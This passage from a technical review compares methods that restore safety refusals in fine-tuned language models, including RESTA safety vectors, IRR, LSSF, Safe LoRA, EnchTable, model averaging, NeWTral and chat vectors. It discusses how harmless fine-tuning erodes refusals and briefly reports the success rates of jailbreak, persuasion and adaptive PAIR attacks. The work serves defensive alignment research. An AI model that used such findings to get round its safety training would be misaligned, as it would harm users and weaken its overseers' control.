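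The safety vector was built with a sample of questions from CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions written for the study. The headline figures therefore leave out CatQA and average the other three tests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over the five fine-tunes. Only the LoRA repairs in the table include DARE.

| Test | Original model | After LoRA | Repaired | After full fine-tuning | Repaired |
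|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 12.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% | 8.6% | 16.5% | 3.6% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 0.8% |

Adding the safety vector lowers the published headline figure from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. The figures for full fine-tuning are a little too low because the published averages for AdversarialQA and DangerousQA don't match the five results they summarise. The table uses recalculated averages, which give a fall from 10.9% to 2.0%, almost the same in proportion.

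A single γ worked better for some fine-tuned models than others. On CatQA, the programming model trained with LoRA fell from 46.4% to 20.9% without DARE, still almost ten times the original rate. The fully fine-tuned Hindi model fell from 8.0% to 1.3%, slightly below the original. These results would fit a λ well above 0.5 for the first model and a bit below it for the second. But the programming model's result could also occur if its training had done damage that the safety vector doesn't cover.

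Trying a larger γ could help to separate these explanations, but Bhardwaj and colleagues report such a test only for the Chinese fine-tune. That model's safety on CatQA climbed to about the original level as γ rose, so 0.5 was too low for it. Its task performance stayed close to the unrepaired model's until γ reached 1.

The repair carried over only partly to other languages. When Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CatQA into Vietnamese and Chinese, the English and Chinese fine-tunes gave harmful answers to 45% to 55% of the questions on average before the repair and 24% to 38% after it. The repaired models' rates were still well above the original model's 10% and 15%.

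Adding the safety vector slightly lowered scores on the trained task, by an average of 2.41% of their value after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. The largest drop was in programming after LoRA, from 15.9% to 14.6%, or two problems out of 164. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested each model only on the task it was fine-tuned for. They didn't test whether the repaired models refused harmless requests, where an overshoot would be most likely to show.

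### Tests on newer models

People who download a fine-tuned model often don't know how its maker trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested this situation with eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven of them fine-tunes and one the base version without instruction training. On average, the eight scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruct model, although one scored 6.2 points higher. RESTA raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 56.7, a gain of 5.8 points, which is slightly more than the average loss. The general ability score of these very small models fell from 7.3 to 6.8, a relative drop of about 7%.

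Seth and colleagues had a worse result with a medical assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations, then tried several repairs and chose a separate coefficient for each.

| Model | Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on AdvBench | MedMCQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After medical training | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
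| Plain addition, coefficient 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, coefficient 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |

RESTA gained 2.5 points on HarmBench, lost 5 on AdvBench and made the model worse at medicine. Plain addition recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench with almost no drawback. In a separate run, adding the vector at full strength reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A large overshoot can therefore break the model, not just make it too cautious.

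This wasn't an exact replication. The SafeTune library makes its safety vector by training an aligned model further on preference data about both helpfulness and harmlessness, then subtracting the earlier weights. The resulting vector mixes the two, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had tried to avoid, and this may partly explain the poor result.

In other runs, Seth and colleagues applied plain addition to models with different amounts of damage. Mathematics training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate only slightly, from 80.3% to 77.5%, and the repair raised it to 96.7%, well above the original. Programming training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, and the repair raised it only to 68.0%. If the coefficients were similar, λ − γ predicts this pattern of overshoot after light damage and shortfall after heavy damage.

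### Does the damage lie along one direction?

RESTA can reuse one vector only if different fine-tunes damage the model in roughly the same direction. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) suggests why they might. It proposes that long early training sets a model's dominant behaviour and that alignment shifts the model only a short distance from it. Later fine-tuning then tends to move the model back towards that behaviour, even when the data is unrelated to safety.

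To test this, they used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" and measured how closely the drift during harmless fine-tuning matched it. The cosine similarity was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, and all 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions. When they blocked movement along this direction during training, harmfulness after 100 steps was 8.5%, compared with 19.0% without the block, and the model learned its task almost as well.

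The blocking experiment matters most because it shows that the drift causes some of the harm. A cosine of 0.65 means that only about 42% of the drift's squared length lies along the reversion direction, and Poppi and Lukas don't claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety. More importantly for RESTA, they measured activations, not weights. Many different weight changes can produce the same change in activations, so a shared direction in activations doesn't guarantee one in weights.

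Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) found in *You Snooze, You Lose* that the weight changes that would make fine-tuned modules safe differ across domains. For each of eight professional domains, they trained one LoRA module on domain data alone and another on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first from the second gives the weight change that would make that domain's module safe. If one safety vector suited every domain, these eight changes should point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.028, and none of the 5,488 comparisons exceeded 0.30. However, the repair method did shift the activations of a module it had not been trained on along a refusal direction taken from the base model.

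Arazzi and colleagues' measurement does not establish their conclusion that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary module safe. They used base models that had never learned to refuse, so their weight changes had to create refusals, whereas RESTA tries to restore them. Many different weight changes may also make the same model safe. The corrections for two domains can be nearly perpendicular even if a third vector works for both, which is roughly what happened when one vector helped all five Llama 2 fine-tunes. The result does make it less likely that the safety vector cancels the exact damage from fine-tuning, as in the RESTA equation. The vector may instead make refusals more likely without reversing that damage.

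The size of the drift is also a poor guide. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes training a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting how far its activations could move. The model still became harmful, even though its activations drifted less than they do in ordinary harmless training.

### The curvature argument

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why harmless training can damage safety. If safety depended on 1,000 directions in a model with a billion weights, a random update would have only about a millionth of its squared length in those directions, so harmless training should almost always miss them. The paper argues that training follows a curved path, which can bend towards the sensitive directions even if it starts at right angles to them. Whether such directions are specific to safety is disputed.

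Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning error at the start, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. After a short training time t:

change in weights ≈ −t × g + ½ t² × Hg

In a toy network where only the second weight matters for safety, if g = (1, 0), the first term doesn't change that weight. But if Hg = (1, 0.5), the second term moves it by 0.25t², so doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the movement from 0.0025 to 0.01.

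Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model starts at its best point for safety. Near such a point, the loss of safety grows with the square of the distance moved in the sensitive directions. Since that distance grows with t², where t is the training time, the loss grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. This could explain why refusals sometimes seem to hold for a while and then collapse.

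The argument is aimed at first-order defences, which find the sensitive directions at the start of fine-tuning and remove any part of an update that lies along them. These defences address the first term but miss the second, unless they repeatedly remeasure the directions during training.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients agreed least with those of harmful training data. The model's attack success rate still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on random examples. Choosing data that seemed safe at the outset prevented some of the damage, but most of it still occurred.

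The evidence for curvature is weaker. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate a measure of how sensitive safe answers are to weight changes. They also scored how far models had moved in those directions by the end of fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the datasets that caused serious harm from those that caused little, but with LoRA it didn't track harm. They did not compute the curvature term, which would have taken too much computing power. The central step of the theory is therefore a proof from assumptions that nobody has checked in a real model.

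Two other findings fit the theory poorly. Springer and colleagues write that every fine-tune increased harmfulness, but their results show that Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 on a five-point harmfulness scale after LoRA training on two harmless datasets, compared with 1.11 before. They also describe alignment as lying in sharply curved directions, but Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the curvature rose again only in the last layers.

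RESTA could still work if the curvature argument is right, because it corrects the weights after training has finished, whatever path they took. But λ would then grow quickly with the length of training, so a γ chosen on a short run would be too small for a long one. Different tasks might also bend the training path into different sensitive directions, and one vector couldn't cancel them all. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds curvature into the repair.

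The same theory suggests why a rough repair can work well. Suppose the loss of safety grows with the square of the distance. If λ is 0.7 and the repair leaves an error of 0.2, then (0.2 / 0.7)², or about 8%, of the original loss remains. If λ is 0.3 and the repair overshoots by 0.2, 44% remains. These estimates hold only for small movements, and the loss here is a difference in the probabilities of good answers, not the share of answers that are harmful.

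### How much does a repair have to restore?

Guo and colleagues think that most of a model's safety remains after fine-tuning. In their account, a fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request much as the aligned model did, but its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. This differs from the RESTA equation, in which fine-tuning removes safety and adding a vector restores it.

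They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation after the final layer with the aligned model's, at the point where the answer to each harmful prompt begins. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words over compliant ones. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the final layer's activation largely determines the next word. Better evidence is their finding that the refusal signal still grew through the fine-tuned model's middle and late layers, where a stronger compliance signal outweighed it.

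Simple repairs also worked well. Without changing the weights, Guo and colleagues made two fine-tuned Llama models begin their answers with words such as "I'm sorry", and attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. Training on 10 safety examples brought the rate to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 safety examples did the same for a model fine-tuned on 5,000.

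This helps to explain how an imprecise vector can restore refusals, since it may only need to make a small change in the last layers. It also means that an owner who can run a short training job may do better with a few safety examples than with RESTA, which requires a vector and a guess at λ. RESTA's advantage is that once someone has made the vector, other people can add it to many fine-tunes of the same model in seconds, without any safety data. But if most of the damage is in the last few layers, adding the whole vector changes many weights that didn't need repair.

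## Do selective repairs work better than adding the whole vector?

Selective repairs usually preserve more of a fine-tuned model's new skill than adding the whole safety vector does, and they restore refusals about as well. Nearly all the evidence comes from papers that introduce a selective method and use RESTA as the baseline, sometimes at a strength where it performs poorly. Those comparisons leave out a much simpler repair, which only scales down the fine-tuned weight changes.

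Adding a whole safety vector also changes weights that matter for the new task but hardly affect refusals, so performance on that task can drop. Selective methods aim to apply only the part of the vector that matters for safety. They differ mainly in whether they select single weights, directions or whole layers.

### Deleting single changes by sign and importance

IRR ("identify, remove, recalibrate") adds nothing from the safety vector. It uses the vector to decide which of the fine-tune's own changes to delete. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, introduced it. (Hu and colleagues' 2023 paper on toxic and untruthful modules has the same main title.) The method works as follows:

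1. Make a safety vector as RESTA does, here by training a copy of the aligned model on 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers.
2. Mark every fine-tuning change whose sign is opposite to the safety vector's entry for the same weight.
3. Score how much each weight matters for refusing. The score is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, measured on the aligned model. A high score means that a small change to the weight would alter the chance of a refusal a lot.
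4. Among the marked changes, delete the share ρ with the highest scores. Those weights return to their values in the aligned model.
5. Adjust the remaining weights to make up for lost skill.

With three weights and ρ set to 50%, steps 2 to 4 might go like this:

| Fine-tuning change | Safety vector | Importance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.1 | 9 | Kept, because the signs agree |
| −0.4 | +0.2 | 7 | Deleted |
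| +0.2 | −0.1 | 1 | Kept, because the weight matters little for refusing |

Step 5 borrows a formula from research on pruning, which removes weights from a network to make it smaller. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the error on the task. When the method deletes a change d in weight i, it shifts the weights by

shift = −(d / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × column i of H⁻¹

Suppose two weights have partly overlapping effects, so that H has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Deleting a change of 0.3 in the first weight then adds 0.15 to the second to compensate, which lowers the estimated rise in task error from 0.09 to 0.0675.

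The main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat with all its weights fine-tuned on school mathematics, programming or Chinese instructions. The moderation model MD-Judge labelled the answers. The jailbreak column covers a fixed set of prompts from five attack methods.

| Fine-tune | Repair | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 19.9% | 64.8% | 43.1 |
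| | RESTA | 0.7% | 23.0% | 41.9 |
| | IRR | 0.4% | 20.4% | 42.9 |
| Programming | None | 30.0% | 72.6% | 19.0 |
| | RESTA | 1.2% | 21.4% | 14.9 |
| | IRR | 1.0% | 18.9% | 19.0 |
| Chinese | None | 10.0% | 43.8% | 36.9 |
| | RESTA | 1.2% | 11.1% | 33.0 |
| | IRR | 1.2% | 14.7% | 37.1 |

The two repairs hardly differ on direct requests, but RESTA lowered the programming model's task score by about a fifth, while IRR barely reduced it. However, RESTA left the Chinese model safer against jailbreaks than IRR did.

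A table with one row per method can mislead, because both methods have a strength setting. The IRR paper therefore also plots task score against safety over a range of settings, which is a fairer comparison, and IRR stays ahead of RESTA on most of the range. The model's owner still has to find a good ρ, which was 60% for mathematics, 10% for programming and 80% for Chinese. For a Llama 3 model trained with LoRA, the researchers tried only 1% to 5%.

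In their ablations, deleting changes at random, or ranking them by importance without checking the sign, made the models lose much more skill as they became safer. Skipping step 5 did only slight harm. With step 5 included, eight examples from the task worked about as well as 1,000.

Apart from step 5, IRR can only return a weight to its value in the aligned model, so it can't overshoot as adding a vector can. However, it may run out of changes to delete. For a test whose training data included 1,000 harmful examples, the researchers added a variant that keeps deleting changes after it has removed all the opposing ones.

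### Adding only the leading components

LSSF ("low-rank safety subspace fusion") does add the safety vector, but only the part that lies along certain directions. It picks the directions that are prominent in the aligned model's outputs while the model refuses:

1. Run 128 harmful questions and their refusals through the aligned model, and record the output of each weight matrix.
2. Use the singular value decomposition to split these outputs into directions, ordered by their strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on.
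3. Choose a number r of directions to keep for that matrix.
4. Project the safety vector's change to the matrix onto those r directions, and add the result to the fine-tuned weights.

The recordings are activations, but the edit changes only weights.

For step 3, the method first turns the strengths into shares, pᵢ = σᵢ² / (sum of all σ²). It then computes an entropy for the first r directions and keeps the smallest r that satisfies

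Hᵣ / Hₙ > η, where Hᵣ = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ)

Here n is the total number of directions and η is a threshold the user sets. If the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first direction covers 31% of the total entropy and the first two cover 71%, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps two. The same threshold applied to the shares themselves would keep only the first, which already has 70%. The entropy rule therefore tends to keep more of the weak directions.

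The number of directions LSSF keeps varies a lot between matrices. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with η at 0.9, the share kept differs by more than 30 percentage points between two matrices of the same attention block. LSSF also strengthens the leading directions. A weight of 1.5 on the top direction enters the projection twice, so it multiplies the safety vector's component along that direction by 2.25.

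*LSSF* reports tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning used LoRA for sorting news stories or Yahoo questions by topic, and updated all the weights for Chinese medical dialogues. The training data also contained harmful examples, which is why so few refusals survived. Task scores are accuracy for the two sorting tasks and, for the medical dialogues, BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers. Llama Guard 3, another moderation model, judged the refusals on CatQA.

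| Model and fine-tune | Task score before repair | RESTA | LSSF | Refusals before repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 19% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen, Yahoo | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 12% | 81% | 99% |
| Qwen, medical | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama, news | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 12% | 72% | 100% |
| Llama, Yahoo | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 12% | 62% | 99% |
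| Llama, medical | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 12% | 97% | 99% |

RESTA did very badly in these results, but the table mostly compares a well-tuned selective repair with too large a multiple of the whole vector. The researchers ran RESTA with a coefficient of 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues had used half that value and had seen task performance start to suffer at about 1. The Llama model that classified only 25% of Yahoo questions correctly also refused only 33% of AdvBench requests, which suggests that it was generally impaired more than cautious.

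A different experiment in the same paper supports selection more strongly. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which raised its AdvBench refusals from 87% to 98%. But the training also lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard from 68.3 to 20.0 and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, from 81.7 to 35.0. The researchers then took the task vector from this training and added only its leading components to the original model. Refusals again reached 98%, while the model scored 68.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and 81.9 on IFEval, slightly above the original model's scores.

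Here the whole vector and the reduced one came from the same training run, so the difference must come from what the projection removed or how strongly the rest was applied. The researchers didn't try the whole vector at a smaller coefficient, which might also have avoided some of the damage. The comparison doesn't show whether the surviving directions are specific to safety.

### Projecting the fine-tune layer by layer

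Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) projects the fine-tuning update instead of the safety vector. For each layer, it subtracts an unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's and finds the directions that the difference spans. The unaligned model can be the public base version, so the method needs no training. Safe LoRA then projects the LoRA update onto those directions, and uses the projected version only in layers where projection changes the update's direction by more than a set amount.

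The logic of Safe LoRA's projection is odd if the RESTA equation holds. Suppose alignment moved a layer only along (1, 0), and the fine-tuning update is (−0.3, 0.4). Projecting the update onto the alignment direction gives (−0.3, 0). This removes the part perpendicular to alignment, which could be the new skill, and keeps the part that runs against alignment. Where Safe LoRA does restore refusals, it probably works for another reason, perhaps because it shrinks the fine-tuning update.

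Its results in the IRR paper fit that suspicion. Safe LoRA made the mathematics model as safe as the original to within 0.04 points on direct requests and 0.03 on jailbreaks, but the model's score fell from 43.1 to 22.6. The programming model's score fell from 19.0 to 11.9. (The results list identical Safe LoRA figures for the mathematics and Chinese models, so at least one row is a mistake. The paper's text repeats the mathematics figure.)

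SafeMERGE, a method from 2025, uses a similar test to find the layers whose updates differ most from the safety directions. It averages each of those updates with the matching update from a module trained on safety data, instead of projecting it, and leaves the other layers unchanged. Averaging can add safe behaviour that projection can't, but it requires safety data and an extra training run for the module.

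### Uneven results across code, mathematics and medicine

In *ENCHTABLE* (November 2025), Wu, Li and colleagues tested whole-vector and selective repairs on three models that other people had fine-tuned from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, for programming, mathematics and medicine. MD-Judge labelled the models' answers to four sets of harmful questions. The researchers' method, EnchTable, has several versions, and the table shows the one that edits only the feed-forward layers.

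| Model | Unsafe answers before repair | RESTA | EnchTable | Task accuracy before repair | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | 10.9% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

(The published average for the unrepaired medical model is 8.3%, but its four results average 10.9%. A summary table at the start of the paper also gives RESTA's mathematics and medical figures as EnchTable's.)

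RESTA made the programming and mathematics models much safer but somewhat less skilled, and it made the medical model less safe and less skilled overall. The medical model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 22.3% to 10.8% on SaladBench, but rose from 11.8% to 42.5% on CatQA and from 2.5% to 29.0% on DangerousQA.

The medical model had the least damage to repair, so an overshoot is a natural explanation. The model complied more rather than refusing too much, and it lost 12 points on medical questions, much like the medical assistant that Seth and colleagues broke by adding a vector at full strength. When the researchers increased EnchTable's strength on the programming model, unsafe answers fell at first and then began to rise, which also suggests an overshoot.

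In other tests RESTA had almost no effect. Unsafe answers went from 64.8% to 64.5% on a Mistral model and from 27.3% to 27.6% on a LoRA-trained programming model. Both models' programming scores stayed the same, so the added vectors were probably too small to matter. But on a Qwen programming model, RESTA cut unsafe answers from 32.4% to 5.6% and lowered accuracy by two points. Much of the variation in RESTA's results may therefore come from the size of the vector, which depends on the model and the training run.

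EnchTable controls that size directly. It multiplies the safety vector by

β × (length of the fine-tune's task vector) / (length of the safety vector)

With β at its default of 0.1, the added safety vector is a tenth as long as the fine-tune's own vector. EnchTable then shrinks it further in layers where its main directions overlap with the fine-tune's. It multiplies each layer's part of the vector by e⁻ˢ, where s measures the overlap. This factor is 1 when there is no overlap and about 0.37 when s is 1. The safety vector comes from harmful fine-tuning on a linear approximation of the model, which is intended to make the vector interfere less with other tasks.

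The researchers removed these parts one at a time on the programming model, using the version that edits attention layers. With the special vector but no scaling, unsafe answers stayed at 80.6% and accuracy didn't change. With an ordinary vector and scaling, unsafe answers fell to 63.7% and accuracy dropped to 57.7%. With both the special vector and scaling, unsafe answers fell to 2.9% and accuracy was 63.2%. Since the unscaled special vector changed neither figure, it must have been too weak, and scaling probably helped here by making it larger. The paper instead describes scaling as a way to limit interference.

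Safe LoRA was even less predictable than RESTA in this study. It cut the LoRA-trained programming model's unsafe answers from 27.3% to 2.7% and lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points. On the downloaded mathematics model, unsafe answers rose to 57.6% and accuracy fell from 59.7% to 3.0%.

EnchTable also performed well against ten kinds of jailbreak, nine static and one adaptive. It was weakest against a persuasion attack that misrepresents the purpose of a request, which still produced unsafe answers from the programming and mathematics models 25% to 45% of the time.

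### Shrinking the fine-tune

If size matters this much, an obvious repair is to change the size of the fine-tune and nothing else. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the aligned model with its own fine-tuned version:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

This is the same as adding the fine-tune's task vector to the aligned model with a coefficient λ below 1. It needs no safety vector, harmful data or training.

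Scaling down the fine-tuning update by λ relies on safety recovering faster than the skill fades. That could happen if the loss of safety grows with the square of the distance from the aligned model, as the curvature argument assumes for small distances. At λ = 0.6, 36% of the safety loss would then remain. The skill may survive because fine-tuning updates are highly redundant, as the success of DARE suggests.

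Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA on four harmless tasks, three times each. WildGuard, a moderation model, judged the answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 1.2% before any fine-tuning:

| Fine-tune | Attack success after fine-tuning | After averaging | Task score of aligned model | After fine-tuning | After averaging |
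|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Medical dialogue | 38.9% | 4.1% | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Programming | 11.7% | 4.3% | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Use of software tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 |

Averaging slightly improved the trained skill in every case and brought the Llama model's ability to follow instructions close to its original level. The gains were smaller elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on reasoning, averaging reduced attack success from 17.9% to 12.3%, compared with 9.1% originally. For the same model trained on software tools, it raised attack success slightly, from 8.1% to 9.4%. Gemma-2-2B had lost little safety before averaging.

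Farn and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best task performance on held-out data, without looking at safety. Choosing the coefficient this way makes the result more impressive, but it doesn't guarantee a safe one. On the Llama medical model, two variants of averaging with coefficients chosen the same way left attack success at 23.4% and 24.3%. A coefficient closer to 1 could explain the difference.

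The method can't make a model much safer than the aligned original, and it can't help when the fine-tune started from a base model with no refusals. Farn and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks or models fine-tuned on harmful data, and they didn't compare the method with RESTA. The papers on IRR, LSSF, EnchTable and NeWTral don't compare their methods with plain averaging.

### Translating unsafe modules into safe ones

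Arazzi and colleagues took the nearly perpendicular corrections they found across professional domains as a reason to compute a different repair for each LoRA module. Their method, NeWTral, trains neural networks whose input and output are both weights:

1. Train about ten pairs of modules in each of the eight domains, one module with safety examples in its data and one without, and keep two pairs per domain for testing.
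2. Train two translators on the remaining pairs, one cautious and one aggressive. Each takes an unsafe module's matrix and predicts the safe one.
3. Train a small router that looks at six statistics of each matrix, such as its average entry, its size and its layer, and outputs a number g between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the repaired matrix as (1 − g) × cautious version + g × aggressive version.

Neither translator is good enough alone. The cautious one moves a module only about a quarter of the distance to its safe partner, which preserves the domain knowledge but leaves too many harmful answers. The aggressive one moves it more than the full distance and replaces the modules for different domains with roughly the same general-purpose safe module. Its outputs for different domains have an average cosine similarity of 0.909, compared with 0.085 between genuinely safe modules.

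Across seven base models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the combined method cut the attack success rate from about 70% to 13%, averaged over three automatic judges. Answers to harmless questions stayed about 88% similar to the unsafe specialist's. Accuracy on domain questions fell by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for modules trained with safety data from the start. The largest models were harder to repair, and 19% to 29% of attacks on Qwen2.5-72B still succeeded, depending on the judge.

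The translators also worked on domains they had never seen, where the attack success rate, as scored by one judge, was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher than with the full training set. They were less effective on 14 public modules from outside the researchers' own pipeline, where the share of coherent harmful answers fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%. Two of the 14 got slightly worse. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful.

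Adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than fixed questions. By one judge's scoring, PAIR, which rewrites its prompt in response to each refusal, succeeded against the repaired modules 27.9% of the time, compared with 12.2% for plain harmful questions. NeWTral offers no protection against a publisher who has the translator and designs a module to defeat it.

Arazzi and colleagues compared NeWTral with Safe LoRA but not with RESTA. Safe LoRA lowered attack success only from 71.4% to 53.7%. Both NeWTral and Safe LoRA had to create refusals in base models, which is harder than restoring lost ones, and Safe LoRA was not designed to do this.

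### What the methods need, and how far their results compare

The methods have very different requirements. RESTA, IRR, LSSF and EnchTable need harmful questions with harmful answers ("harmful pairs" in the table) to train an unaligned copy of the model.

| Method | Unaligned counterpart | Safety data | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Yes | Harmful pairs | One short harmful fine-tune per aligned model |
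| IRR | Yes | Harmful pairs and refusals, plus a few task examples | Same as RESTA |
| LSSF | Yes | Harmful pairs and about 128 refusals | Same as RESTA |
| Safe LoRA | Yes, but a public base model will do | None | None |
| SafeMERGE | Yes, but a public base model will do | Safety examples | One safety fine-tune |
| EnchTable | Yes | Harmful pairs | One linearised harmful fine-tune per aligned model |
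| Averaging with the aligned model | No | None | None |
| NeWTral | No | None for the user, safety examples for the publisher | None for the user, dozens of module pairs and the translators for the publisher |

Percentages from different papers can't be used to rank these methods, because the papers tested different models and used different judges. IRR's 1% comes from a Llama 2 chat model that had lost some of its refusals, while NeWTral's 13% comes from base models that never had any. MD-Judge labelled the answers for IRR and EnchTable, Llama Guard 3 for LSSF, and WildGuard for averaging. NeWTral's figure is an average over three judges, one of which only checks for the wording of a refusal. Even results on a shared test such as CatQA aren't comparable if the models and judges differ.

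RESTA's results vary widely with the set-up. Repairing a mathematics model with RESTA lowered its mathematics score by 1.1 points in the IRR paper and by 15.4 points in the EnchTable paper. The two papers used different models, safety vectors and mathematics tests.

Comparisons within one paper are safer if each method runs at a sensible strength. IRR's curves come closest to meeting that condition, and they show selective repair working better. But averaging is the natural first choice for an owner who still has the aligned original, because testing coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 takes nine additions and nine evaluations.

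## Can alignment be moved to a different model?

Adding a weight difference can transfer alignment from one language model to a close relative, such as a copy of the same base model with further training in another language. It fails between models trained separately, even if they have the same architecture. Researchers have partly overcome this limit for image classifiers, but there is little evidence that their methods would transfer refusals between unrelated language models.

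### The chat vector

A group that wants a Chinese assistant can take a public, mostly English base model and pre-train it further on Chinese text. The result is fluent but not aligned, and repeating the alignment training would take human preference data in Chinese. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, borrowed the alignment from the English chat model instead:

chat vector = chat model − base model

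new chat model = base model after further pre-training + chat vector

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided this kind of difference because it also includes the effects of helpfulness training. Those effects are useful here because the Chinese model lacks them too.

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They compared the chat vector with fine-tuning this Chinese model on about 80,000 Chinese instructions and answers, and with giving Llama 2 Chat both the Chinese training and the fine-tuning. For 80 translated questions, GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. GPT-3.5 judged answers to 1,400 safety prompts in seven categories, and the table shows the average across categories.

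| Route to a Chinese assistant | Instruction score | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese pre-training, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 21.4% |
| Chat model, Chinese pre-training, fine-tuning | 6.46 | 7.9% |
| Base model, Chinese pre-training, chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1% |
| Base model, Chinese pre-training, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4% |

The most useful comparison is with the model in the second row, which started with all of Llama 2's alignment training. The Chinese training then seems to have removed some of it, much as fine-tuning on harmless data does. Adding the vector after the Chinese training avoids that loss.

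The safety gain was uneven. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the chat vector alone cut the rate of unsafe answers from 66.0% to 13.5% on insult prompts but raised it from 1.5% to 5.5% on physical harm prompts. On a Chinese translation of RealToxicityPrompts, the vector lowered the Chinese base model's average toxicity score from 0.16 to 0.07.

The evidence on multi-turn conversation is a single example, in which a user asked the models to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". The model that started as Llama 2 Chat failed to recall it after the Chinese training. The fine-tuned model with the chat vector recalled it, even though the fine-tuning data had no multi-turn conversations.

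The method also worked on a Korean version of Llama 2, which scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with ordinary fine-tuning. For Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral, adding Mistral's chat vector at half strength produced a score of 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version. All these scores come from automatic judges.

### Replies in the wrong language

Llama 2 Chat tends to answer in English, and the chat vector can carry this tendency along with the refusals. The problem was worst in Chinese-LLaMA, a public model that other developers had already trained on Chinese:

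| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Coefficient | Instruction score | Unsafe answers | Safety answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 1 | 7.07 | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.5 | 4.61 | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 7.58 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 7.86 | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.5 | 7.89 | 0.4% | 100% |

Without fine-tuning, neither coefficient gave a model that was both safe and reliably answered in Chinese. The 0.7% in the first row mostly measures how safely the model answers in English. Fine-tuning first and then adding half the vector solved both problems, but the fine-tuned model was already quite safe, so adding the vector could only improve safety a little.
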